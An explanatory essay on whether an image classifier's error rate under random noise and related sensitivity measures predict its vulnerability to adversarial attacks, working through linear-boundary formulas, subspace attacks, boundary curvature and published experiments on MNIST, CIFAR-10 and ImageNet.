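# Using sensitivity to small input perturbations as a proxy for adversarial vulnerability

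## The measurements and the vulnerability they are meant to predict

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. In the usual case, the input is a photograph, and changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice makes an image classifier mislabel an object it had recognised, often with high confidence. Researchers measure a model's vulnerability by attacking it, which means searching for such alterations and counting how often the search succeeds. The search takes a lot of computation, and a failed search is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because a better one might have succeeded.

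Researchers also use a simpler measurement as a proxy for an adversarial attack. They perturb the input slightly, at random or along the model's gradient, and record how far the output moves or how often the answer flips. The idea is plausible, since a model whose output changes a lot under small perturbations should be easier to fool than one whose output barely moves. Whether it holds depends on which measurement is used and what it is meant to predict.

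Early experiments gave reason to doubt that sensitivity to random noise predicts adversarial vulnerability. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and compared their effect with that of random noise. They trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify each digit. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) produced errors on every test digit. Gaussian noise of the same size produced errors on only 2.2% to 2.6% of them, and the networks already got about 2% wrong without noise. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the vulnerability to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets thousands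 of tiny changes add up. They also tested training on noisy digits as a defence, but the resulting networks still got 86% to 90% of adversarial digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for an undefended network and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples.

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) counted an image as broken if any of up to 700,000 random perturbations fooled the model. Attacks of equal size still broke far more images, except at large sizes. Yet tolerance of noise and vulnerability to attack may reflect the same underlying property. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples follow from the errors a model makes under random noise. If the decision boundary is roughly flat, even a small error rate in noise implies that some error lies very close to the original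 image. If they are right, the noise measurement contains information about adversarial vulnerability, though that information still has to be extracted.

### One image and its distance to the boundary

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A classifier receives the picture as a vector x of d = 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function f that turns x into ten scores, one per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If a picture of a cat scores 5.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and less for everything else, its margin is 2.0. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two classes tie, which makes the margin zero.

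A perturbation δ is another vector of 3,072 numbers, added to the image. Its size depends on the norm. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary length of the vector, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, limits perturbations on CIFAR-10 to 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every coordinate of the cat image has a Euclidean length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. A proxy therefore has to match the norm of the attack it is supposed to predict.

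The adversarial distance r is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, in other words the distance from the cat to the decision boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it as

r(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : answer(x + δ) ≠ answer(x) },

and note that it is also the largest radius within which the answer stays constant. Computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks. An attacker with budget ε has something to find whenever r is smaller than ε.

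The definitions assume that the perturbation does not change the true label, so an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Given that assumption, a changed answer is sure to be wrong only if the model's original answer was right. If the model already mistakes the cat for a truck, a perturbation can move its answer to another wrong class or to the right one. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures both the share of inputs whose answer an attacker can change and the drop in accuracy, which is never larger than that share.

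Adversarial distance is measured for a single input. For a whole model, leaderboards report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still answers correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard answers 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. The average robust accuracy of the 98 models in that category is 53.44%.

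### How an attack searches, and what a failure means

Most attacks follow the gradient. Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Differentiate the loss with respect to the 3,072 input coordinates and the result shows, for each coordinate, whether raising or lowering it hurts the model more. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the direction of each derivative and spends the whole budget at once:

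x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Suppose the cat's margin is 2.0 and its derivative with respect to a typical coordinate has magnitude 0.03. Moving one coordinate by 8/255 lowers the margin by less than 0.001, but moving all 3,072, each in its harmful direction, lowers it by about 2.9. If the model stays roughly linear over that range, it will classify the cat as a dog. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the ratio of the worst-case effect to the typical random effect grows with the square root of d.

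Real networks are nonlinear, so the direction that increases the loss fastest at the original input may not do so farther away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. It usually starts at a random point within the perturbation budget, steps along the sign of the gradient, and moves the result back within the budget if it falls outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at distinct points with nearly equal losses, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also made PGD the core of adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples as the model learns and trains it to classify them correctly.

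Suppose PGD finds a misclassified version of the cat at Euclidean distance 0.4. Then r is at most 0.4, since a closer one may exist. Suppose instead that PGD searches within distance 0.5 and finds no misclassified version. r could still be less than 0.5, because a failed attack puts no bound on it. Over a test set, the evaluator counts each failed attack as a correct answer, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Both kinds of error make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues list ordinary causes such as a bad step size or too few steps, and a more serious one is gradient masking, where the gradients mislead the search. Their remedy is AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs for which the earlier ones failed.

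Verification bounds robustness from below by proving that no adversarial example exists within some radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs with such a proof. This share can never exceed accuracy under attack. The bounds from verification and attacks can be far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) bounded r from both sides for ten MNIST digits, and for networks with normal or adversarial training, the proven radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance PGD found.

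Every test of a proxy is therefore awkward, because the "true" distance it is compared with is normally the output of an attack. The problem looks manageable on well-studied models. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated distances with FAB, an attack that tries to minimise the size of the perturbation, and calculated the share of correctly classified images with distances above 8/255. On CIFAR-10, that share differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average.

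### Four candidate proxies

In the table below, a forward pass is one run of the model on one input, and a backward pass is the computation of derivatives that follows it.

| Proxy | What one computes at an input | Access | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise error rate | Share of randomly perturbed copies that the model answers wrongly | The predicted class | One forward pass per copy, often thousands of copies |
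| Average output change | Mean distance between the model's scores or probabilities on the clean input and on perturbed copies | Scores or probabilities | One forward pass per copy; every copy gives a graded reading, even if the answer holds |
| Gradient norm | Length of the vector of derivatives of a loss, score or margin | The weights of a differentiable model | One forward and one backward pass |
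| Largest singular value of the Jacobian | Greatest change in the scores per unit of perturbation, over all directions, for small perturbations | The weights of a differentiable model | Several forward and backward passes, much like PGD |

The noise error rate is the easiest measurement to interpret. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses its complement, the probability that the model's answer stays the same under Gaussian noise of scale σ. This distinguishes an input where the model is right across 99% of the surrounding region from one where it is right across only 1%, even if an attack succeeds on both. The measurement does take a fair amount of computation. For small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the paper needed about 10,000 noisy copies per input to get a stable estimate, while the PGD runs that Ford and colleagues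 used to find the nearest errors to noisy images took 200 steps each. Its advantages are that it requires no access to the model's internals and does not depend on a choice of step size.

Average output change requires slightly more access to the model than the error rate does, but it captures changes that the error rate misses. For example, if noise cuts the cat's margin from 2.0 to 0.3, the error rate does not change. For models that output probabilities, the distance can be a divergence between the clean and perturbed distributions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for language models, and its options include total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence.

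The gradient norm gives the prediction that FGSM relies on, without running the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. If the attack's size is measured in the Euclidean norm, the dual norm is also Euclidean. If it is measured in the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives. For the cat's margin, that sum is 3,072 × 0.03, or about 92, and multiplying this by an ε of 8/255 gives the same 2.9 as before.

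For the cat image, the Jacobian is a table of 10 by 3,072 derivatives, and its largest singular value measures how strongly the scores respond to a small perturbation in the direction that changes them most. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, compute it by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a direction, random at first, by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, and rescales the result. Their training with this quantity as a penalty takes as much computation as adversarial training with PGD, so it saves little over using an attack. Like average output change, the largest singular value also counts changes that don't affect the classification. A perturbation that raises all ten scores equally can change the output a lot without bringing the cat closer to being classified as a dog.

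### Three uses for a proxy

A developer choosing between two defences needs to rank models. An operator deciding which predictions to distrust needs to rank inputs within one model. Someone who has to state how large a perturbation the cat image will withstand needs an absolute distance. Papers on sensitivity often show that a measurement works for one of these uses and leave the reader to assume that it works for the others.

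The margin can rank inputs well within a model but be misleading when used to compare models. Ngnawé and colleagues used it to rank inputs within adversarially trained models and found rank correlations with adversarial distance of up to 0.86, though the correlations were clearly lower for two of their models. Multiplying all ten of a classifier's scores by ten leaves its answers, its adversarial distances and the ranking of inputs unchanged. But every margin becomes ten times larger, so anyone comparing margins across models would wrongly conclude that this one had become much more robust. The gradient norm of a score also depends on the scale of the scores, but the noise error rate doesn't, since it depends only on answers.

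A sensitivity measure can also rank models correctly by vulnerability while misranking the inputs to each model. Its average over ten thousand images may distinguish a defended model from an undefended one even when its value for any single image is mostly noise. If a model's robust accuracy is zero, its inputs differ little in vulnerability because they all lie close to the decision boundary.

A measure that ranks some models correctly by adversarial vulnerability may not do so for all models. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on accuracy under random perturbations and under attack. Adversarial training generally improved both. Training aimed at random perturbations improved accuracy under those perturbations and kept more clean accuracy than adversarial training did, but left models less accurate under attack. Ranking by error rate under noise can therefore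 appear to work on a set of undefended and adversarially trained models, yet overestimate the adversarial robustness of a noise-trained model added later.

Predicting absolute distance is the most demanding use of a proxy, because a proxy that overstated every distance fivefold would still rank models and inputs perfectly. CLEVER, the score proposed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates the distance itself by dividing the margin by an estimate of the steepest slope near the input. With a margin of 2.0 and a slope of 5 per unit, the cat should be safe out to 0.4. If the true slope somewhere nearby is 10, the guarantee covers only 0.2, and 0.4 is no longer a reliable lower bound. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes CLEVER's lower-bound estimates as often incorrect and slow to compute.

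## Why random and worst-case perturbations differ: the linear case

For a linear classifier, both the adversarial distance and the noise error rate have exact formulas, so one can work out how much random noise reveals about the worst case. Suppose the cat image's margin is a linear function of its pixels,

g(x) = w·x + b.

Here w is a vector of d weights, w·x is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The weights are the derivatives of the margin, and in a linear model they are the same at every point. The decision boundary, where g = 0, is therefore a plane perpendicular to w. This is the half-space model, in which the classifier gets every image on the far side of the plane wrong.

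Adding a perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ. Among all perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the one that points straight against w lowers the margin most, by ‖w‖ for each unit of length. The margin therefore reaches zero at a distance of

r = g(x) / ‖w‖.

If each of the cat image's derivatives has the magnitude of 0.03 assumed earlier, ‖w‖ is 0.03 × √3,072 ≈ 1.66, and the margin of 2.0 puts the boundary at r ≈ 2.0/1.66 ≈ 1.20. In the maximum norm, the sum of the derivatives' magnitudes, about 92, replaces ‖w‖, so changing each coordinate by 2.0/92 ≈ 0.022, or about 5.5/255, is enough to reach the boundary.

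A random direction can be written as a vector of length 1, so its squared components along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1. No axis is favored, so the squared component along w averages 1/d, and the component itself is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. Moving the cat image one unit in this direction brings it only about 0.018 units closer to the boundary or takes it that much farther away, so it has to move about √d·r to get there, which is 67 units for this image. Two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √3,072 ≈ 55 units apart, so a typical random direction leaves the range of valid images before it reaches the boundary.

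For any one random direction, √d·r gives only the order of magnitude of the distance to the boundary. In high dimensions, the direction's component along w is close to a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√d, and it can easily be near zero. Even if we search both forwards and backwards, about one direction in twenty crosses the plane before 0.5 × √d·r, and about one in twenty needs more than 16 × √d·r. A single random direction therefore gives a poor estimate of r even when the boundary is flat. Real networks look similar. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note that the boundary appears far from the image in most random cross-sections of the input space, although some directions reach it almost immediately.

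### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise that lies along w affects the margin. Gaussian noise has the same spread in all directions, so this part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the value of d. The answer changes when it carries the image at least r towards the boundary. The noise error rate μ is therefore exactly

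μ = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Turned round, the formula gives the adversarial distance from an error rate: r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues work through an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. A standard normal variable falls below −2.33 one time in a hundred, so the distance r to the boundary is 2.33σ, or about 0.23. The typical noise vector has length σ√d, which for CIFAR-10 is 5.54, or 24 times r. In three dimensions, the same σ and error rate give the same r, but the typical noise vector has length 0.17, shorter than r. The error-rate formula does not include dimension, which affects only the length of the noise. Each extra coordinate makes the noise vector longer without pushing it nearer to the boundary.

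This explains why early comparisons at equal size found so little effect from noise. Gaussian noise is about as long as the shortest successful attack when σ = r/√d, and the error rate is then Φ(−√d). For a linear classifier of MNIST digits, with d = 784, that rate is around 10⁻¹⁷². At that rate, Szegedy and colleagues would almost certainly have seen no new errors in any feasible number of noisy digits, and they would have learned nothing about how far away the boundary was.

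Noise becomes informative when σ, rather than the length of the whole noise vector, is comparable with r. The error rate is 16% at σ = r, 2.3% at σ = r/2, and about 3 in 10 million at σ = r/5. The cat image, with r = 1.20, would practically never change class at σ = 0.1. An evaluator would have to raise σ to about 0.52 to see a 1% error rate. That is a standard deviation of 132/255 on the usual pixel scale, whereas an attacker needs only 5.5/255.

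The formula assumes a single plane, but a ten-class classifier has up to nine around the cat image, one for each rival class. If r is the distance to the nearest plane, the error rate is at least Φ(−r/σ) and at most nine times that. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, r is therefore between 0.23 and 0.31. The range is narrow because the tail of the normal distribution is steep, so a small increase in r reduces Φ(−r/σ) ninefold.

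### Noise of a fixed length, and noise of a fixed size per pixel

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same flat boundary. They consider noise spread uniformly over a ball of radius R around the image, where R is at least r, and prove that

probability of crossing the plane ≤ ½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

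The bound holds because the errors are the points in the cap that the plane cuts off the ball. This cap fits inside half of a smaller ball, of radius √(R² − r²), centred on the point of the plane nearest the image. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius raised to the power d, so dividing the half-ball's volume by the original ball's gives the formula.

The table shows the value of the bound for noise balls 2, 10 and 25 times as wide as the adversarial distance.

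| Input dimension | R = 2r | R = 10r | R = 25r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.0097 | 0.27 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.043 |

These are upper limits. The true probability is 0.16 rather than 0.32 in the first cell, and about 0.013 rather than 0.043 in the last. In three dimensions, a few dozen samples from a ball of radius 2r would reveal the boundary. On CIFAR-10, no feasible number would, and even with a radius of 10r the expected number is at least ten million. Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods which use random noise to look for adversarial vulnerability may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. Their experiments on trained networks support this conclusion.

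This result is compatible with Ford and colleagues' finding that a modest error rate reveals the distance to the boundary, because the two analyses hold different quantities fixed as d grows. Sutton and colleagues fix the length of the noise, R, so its component along w shrinks like R/√d. Gaussian noise has a fixed σ instead, so its length grows like σ√d. Substituting R = σ√d into the bound gives, for large d, ½·exp(−r²/2σ²), which does not depend on d. The error rate does fall exponentially with d if the noise is kept only a few times longer than the attack. An evaluator can avoid this by using much longer noise, provided that the boundary stays flat out to where that noise lands.

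Noise with a fixed maximum change per pixel belongs in the same category as Gaussian noise because its length grows with the number of coordinates, d. The squared length is the sum of the squared coordinates, so if each coordinate contributes a similar amount, doubling d doubles the squared length. Uniform noise between −c and c in every coordinate has a typical length of c√(d/3). With c = 8/255, this is 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 7.0 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, even though the limit per pixel is the same. Sutton and colleagues point this out and warn that it affects whether the probability of an error goes to zero.

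They also describe a case in which noise of fixed length does work. If there is no gap between two classes, typical points in high dimensions lie extremely close to the boundary, and noise flips a share of the answers that does not vanish as d grows. So the difficulty depends on a gap. When the margin is wide compared with R/√d, noise rarely crosses the boundary, but an attack can still cross it with a small perturbation.

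The shape of the noise matters too. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, ask how large noise has to be before a chosen small share of the draws changes the answer, and compare that size with the adversarial distance in the same norm. For Euclidean noise the ratio is √d, up to a constant that depends on the chosen share. For uniform noise limited in the maximum norm, √d gives way to

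(sum of the absolute weights) / ‖w‖.

If all the weights have the same magnitude, as in the cat example, the ratio is again √d. If the classifier uses only one pixel, the ratio is 1, and random noise does about as well as an attack because there are no changes across pixels to coordinate. A classifier that relies equally on 100 pixels and ignores the rest has a ratio of 10, however large the image. For weights chosen at random, the ratio is about 0.8√d. In the maximum norm, then, the gap between random and worst-case perturbations depends on how many pixels the classifier uses, and the ratio is at most √d.

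The variance of Gaussian noise can also differ by direction. Franceschi and colleagues show that the ratio then depends on how much of the variance falls along w. It stays near √d when the noise has no special relation to w, and falls when the noise is concentrated in directions the classifier is sensitive to. This suggests one way to make random testing more efficient, but choosing those directions requires some knowledge of w.

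### Random subspaces

Between a single random direction and a full attack there is a middle case. Pick m random directions, and let an attacker combine them in any way but use no others. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, call this the semi-random regime. The m directions span a subspace, a flat slice of the input space with m dimensions. Each perpendicular axis of the slice captures on average 1/d of the squared length of w, so the slice as a whole captures m/d of it, and the part of w inside the slice has a length of about √(m/d)·‖w‖. The best the attacker can do is to move against that part. The smallest fooling perturbation in the subspace therefore has length

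about √(d/m)·r.

Setting m = d gives the full attack, and m = 1 gives a single random direction. Intermediate values of m are dangerous because the required perturbation grows only as the square root of d/m. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum. For an ImageNet photograph, a single random direction requires a perturbation almost 400 times the minimum, and ten random directions reduce that to about 120 times.

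The estimate also becomes more reliable as m grows, because a larger slice averages over more directions. *Robustness of classifiers* shows that for one flat boundary and m of at least 250, the true length lies within about 15% of √(d/m)·r with 90% probability. For m = 1, the corresponding bounds are 0.3 and 33 times √d·r. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for the half-space case, where the captured part of w is shorter than (√(m/d) − t)·‖w‖ with probability at most 2·exp(−t²d/2). On CIFAR-10 with m = 31, this guarantees that the slice captures at least half the expected length about 96% of the time.

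Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the relation on attack success instead of distance. They ran PGD in random m-dimensional subspaces on a small MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network, with many combinations of m and attack budget ε. If the linear picture is right, the success rate should depend only on ε·√(m/d) for Euclidean budgets. For maximum-norm budgets it should depend only on ε·m/d, because an attacker who controls m pixels can add up only m of the d harmful effects. When they plotted success against these quantities, the curves for different m nearly coincided. In the cat example, a budget of 8/255 on every pixel lowers the margin by 2.9. To lower it by the necessary 2.0, the attacker has to control about 69% of the pixels, or 35% if the budget doubles.

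The agreement covers only three undefended image classifiers and random subspaces. It was also weaker when the budget limited the sum of the absolute changes. Under that limit, the best attack on a linear model puts the entire change into one pixel, and averaging over many pixels no longer helps.

### How flat the boundary has to be

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and the curvature affects long perturbations more than short ones. Suppose the boundary bends away from its tangent plane like a large circle with curvature κ (1 divided by the radius). At a sideways distance t from the point nearest the image, the boundary is about κt²/2 from the plane. The smallest fooling perturbation in a random subspace has length about √(d/m)·r, nearly all of it sideways, so at that distance the boundary has shifted by about κr²d/(2m). The linear estimate holds if this shift is small compared with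 r, which requires κr to be small compared with m/d.

The condition in *Robustness of classifiers* has exactly this form:

κ·r ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)·(m/d).

Fawzi and colleagues consider the largest ball on each side of the boundary between two classes that touches it at a given point without crossing it. They define κ as the inverse of the smallest radius of these balls over all boundary points, so a plane has κ = 0. ζ₂ depends on m and the confidence required, and is close to 1 once m is in the hundreds. Under this condition, the length of the smallest perturbation stays within constant factors of √(d/m)·r, as in the linear case.

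With m/d = 1/100, the condition requires a radius of curvature at least 500 times the adversarial distance. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the required radius would be over 15,000 times that distance even if ζ₂ were 1, and ζ₂ is about 1,000 at m = 1 and the confidence level that Fawzi and colleagues plot. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about single directions in a real network. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the √d relation may hold even when the condition is not met.

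Fawzi and colleagues checked the relation on four networks by finding the smallest perturbation in a random subspace that fooled the network and dividing its length by √(d/m)·r. A ratio of 1 means perfect agreement. With m/d = 1/100, the ratio for VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, averaged 1.04 with a standard deviation of 0.08 over 1,000 images. The ratio was 1.04 ± 0.06 for VGG-F, another ImageNet network, 1.10 ± 0.19 for a small CIFAR-10 network, and 1.05 ± 0.34 for a small MNIST network. The spread is widest on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight directions.

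The agreement is impressive, but the experiment tested attacks inside subspaces. On ImageNet, 1% of the dimensions is about 1,500 directions, and an optimiser picked the best combination of them for each image. The experiment does not show that the distance along one random direction, or the error rate under ordinary noise, is equally predictable.

Franceschi and colleagues address that question more directly, because they tested plain random draws. They also replace the curvature condition with a looser one, which requires the boundary to stay between two parallel planes, at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the image, within the distance that the noise reaches. The boundary can be jagged between these planes, so the condition suits networks built from piecewise linear functions. The linear bounds then hold with an extra factor of 1 − γ or 1 + γ.

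Their main experiment looked for the noise size at which 1.5% of draws changed the answer. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then used it to predict the noise tolerance of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. The predictions were accurate for sparse, Euclidean and per-pixel noise. They also treated rounding pixel values as uniform noise and correctly predicted that most photographs would keep their label when stored with about 3 bits.

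A third test added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. The tolerated size was expected to lie between 0.5 and 2 times √d·r. This roughly held for most of the 30,000 images, but images with large white areas tolerated more noise. The theory assumes that the noise points in a random direction relative to the boundary, and this noise does not, because white pixels are often background.

None of these experiments measured κ. Fawzi and colleagues considered it too difficult to estimate in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where three classes met. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) have since measured curvature directly on CIFAR-10 networks, using a formula they derived from differential geometry because the formulas in earlier papers disagreed. The boundary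 curves notably more within subspaces built from adversarial directions than within random ones. Adversarial training flattens the boundary, especially within the adversarial subspaces. Random directions mostly miss the curved parts, which helps explain why the linear formulas work so well for random perturbations even though κ, the worst curvature anywhere on the boundary, may violate the theorem's condition.

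Paiton and colleagues also report a finding that is harder to fit to a flat boundary. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest adversarial example, then for the nearest one at right angles to it, and so on, and found 50 such directions every time. A linear classifier with ten classes would have only about nine nearby ones. The distance also grows slowly from one direction to the next. At a Euclidean distance of 0.25, an undefended network had an accuracy of 1.9% along the first direction and only 10.5% along the tenth. Noise can cause an error near such an image in more ways than a single plane allows, so the formula r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) would tend to place the boundary too close. The steep tail of the normal distribution keeps this underestimate small. If 50 separate planes all lay at the same distance, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 would correspond to an r of at most 0.35, compared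 with 0.23 for one plane.

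## Measuring errors under random noise

To measure a model's error rate under noise, an evaluator chooses a noise distribution and its scale, draws random perturbations, counts the model's errors on the perturbed inputs, and reports the rate with an interval. Most of these steps are routine, but choosing the scale requires care because it determines whether the result is relevant to attacks.

Gaussian noise is the usual choice, and the formula Φ(−r/σ) assumes it. But the shape of the distribution matters little if each coordinate receives independent noise. Han and colleagues point out that the change in the margin is then a sum of thousands of small independent terms, so it is nearly normal by the central limit theorem. Uniform noise between −c and c therefore acts much like Gaussian noise with σ = c/√3. The approximation fails for a model that relies on only a few pixels, and for perturbations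 such as a brightness change, which shifts all the pixels together. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for evaluators who don't know which distribution to assume.

Zhang and colleagues count an error when the model's answer on the noisy image differs from the true label. Han and colleagues compare that answer with the model's answer on the clean image instead. The two counts agree on images that the model classifies correctly, which are the ones that matter for attacks. The evaluator also has to decide whether to clip noisy pixels to the valid range. Clipping keeps the input a valid image, but it shortens the noise and makes it depend on the image, so the formula no longer holds exactly.

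More draws narrow the confidence interval around the measured error rate. Ten errors in 1,000 draws give a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A hundred errors in 10,000 draws give the same rate, with an interval from about 0.8% to 1.2%. If the true rate is μ, the chance of seeing no errors in N draws is (1 − μ)^N, which falls to 5% when μ is about 3/N. An evaluator who sees no errors can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/N, or 0.15% after 2,000 draws. For models that output numbers instead of classes, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) defines a similar bound as the smallest value that the model's mean squared error under noise stays below with a chosen probability.

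### The scale of the noise

In the flat-boundary example from the previous section, noise that caused errors 1% of the time was about 24 times as long as r on CIFAR-10. The ratio is √d/2.33, so it rises to 167 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph.

A test with noise of the same length as the attack budget will almost always find no errors, which is only weak evidence of robustness. Zero errors in 2,000 draws put the error rate below 0.15%, which for a flat boundary means that r is at least 2.97σ. If the noise vectors have length L, the boundary is at least L/19 away for a CIFAR-10 classifier and at least L/131 away for an ImageNet classifier, so the test rules out only attacks 19 or 131 times smaller than the budget. Raising the number of draws to a million improves the CIFAR-10 figure only to L/12. Doubling σ and keeping 2,000 draws would improve it more, provided that the model still made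 no errors.

The right noise scale σ depends on r, which the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator can start with a small σ, double it until errors appear, and spend most of the draws at a scale where the error rate is a few per cent. Images differ in their distance from the boundary, so a single σ will be too small for some and too large for others. Very large noise also pushes many pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. The cat image from the earlier sections needs σ = 0.52 for a 1% error rate, and noise of that scale puts between a third and a half of the pixel values outside the range.

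### What 2,000 random perturbations found

Sutton and colleagues compared random noise with attacks image by image. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a dataset of German traffic signs into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a small convolutional network on each. They attacked every correctly classified image and recorded the length of the shortest successful perturbation they found. Then they tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image where the attack had succeeded, drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length. They did the same with two ready-made ImageNet classifiers on 20,480 photographs.

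The table shows results for test images. For the three smaller datasets, each figure is a median over the problems that pair each class with the next.

| | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet50) | Flat-boundary limit for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by the attack | 53.01% | 77.00% | 89.96% | 94.2% | |
| Of those, fooled by noise at 2 times the attack's length | 0.09% | 0.36% | 0.17% | virtually none | 10⁻¹⁸⁷ % |
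| At 5 times | 13.35% | 5.1% | 2.57% | virtually none | 6 × 10⁻²³ % |
| At 10 times | 57.43% | 36.07% | 40.57% | 2.5% | 0.02% |

The other ImageNet network, VGG19, gave a similar result. The attack fooled it on 97.07% of images, and random noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation fooled it on 1.4% of those images.

These percentages are the share of images for which the network misclassified at least one of 2,000 noisy copies. The error rate per draw is much lower. In examples from Sutton and colleagues, the network misclassified a cat in 83 of 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's length, and an aeroplane in only 4. They used the same 2,000 perturbations for every image, so a single draw that happened to exploit a shared weakness could have caused errors on many images.

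At these lengths, random noise is a poor way to detect adversarial vulnerability. Testing the CIFAR-10 networks with noise five times as long as the attacks would have missed more than 97% of the vulnerable images.

### Why noise found more errors than a flat boundary allows

The last column of the table gives the largest share of images that noise should fool if the boundary is flat and the attack's length equals r. It is the previous section's bound for noise drawn from a ball, multiplied by 2,000, the number of draws. Noise fooled far more images than that. At ten times the attack's length, the observed share on CIFAR-10 is about 2,000 times the bound. On ImageNet the bound is below 10⁻³²⁰ even after allowing for all 999 other classes, so noise should have fooled no images.

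One possible explanation is how Sutton and colleagues computed the attacks. For each image, they calculated the gradient of the loss once, at the clean image, and tried 256 step lengths between 0 and 5 along that direction. Unlike PGD, their attack never recomputed the gradient, so the length they recorded is only an upper bound on r, as they note.

A modest overestimate of r would be enough to explain the CIFAR-10 results. If the boundary is flat, an image has an even chance of failing at least once in 2,000 draws when the noise is about 16 times as long as r. If the recorded attack was 1.6 times longer than necessary, noise recorded as 10 times r was really 16 times r. The failures at 5 times and 2 times r require overestimates by factors of about 3.3 and 8, but only for 2.57% and 0.17% of the images. The cat and the aeroplane fit this explanation. Their error rates of 4.15% and 0.2% would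 put a flat boundary at distances of about 0.61 and 0.20, compared with attack lengths of 1.94 and 0.39.

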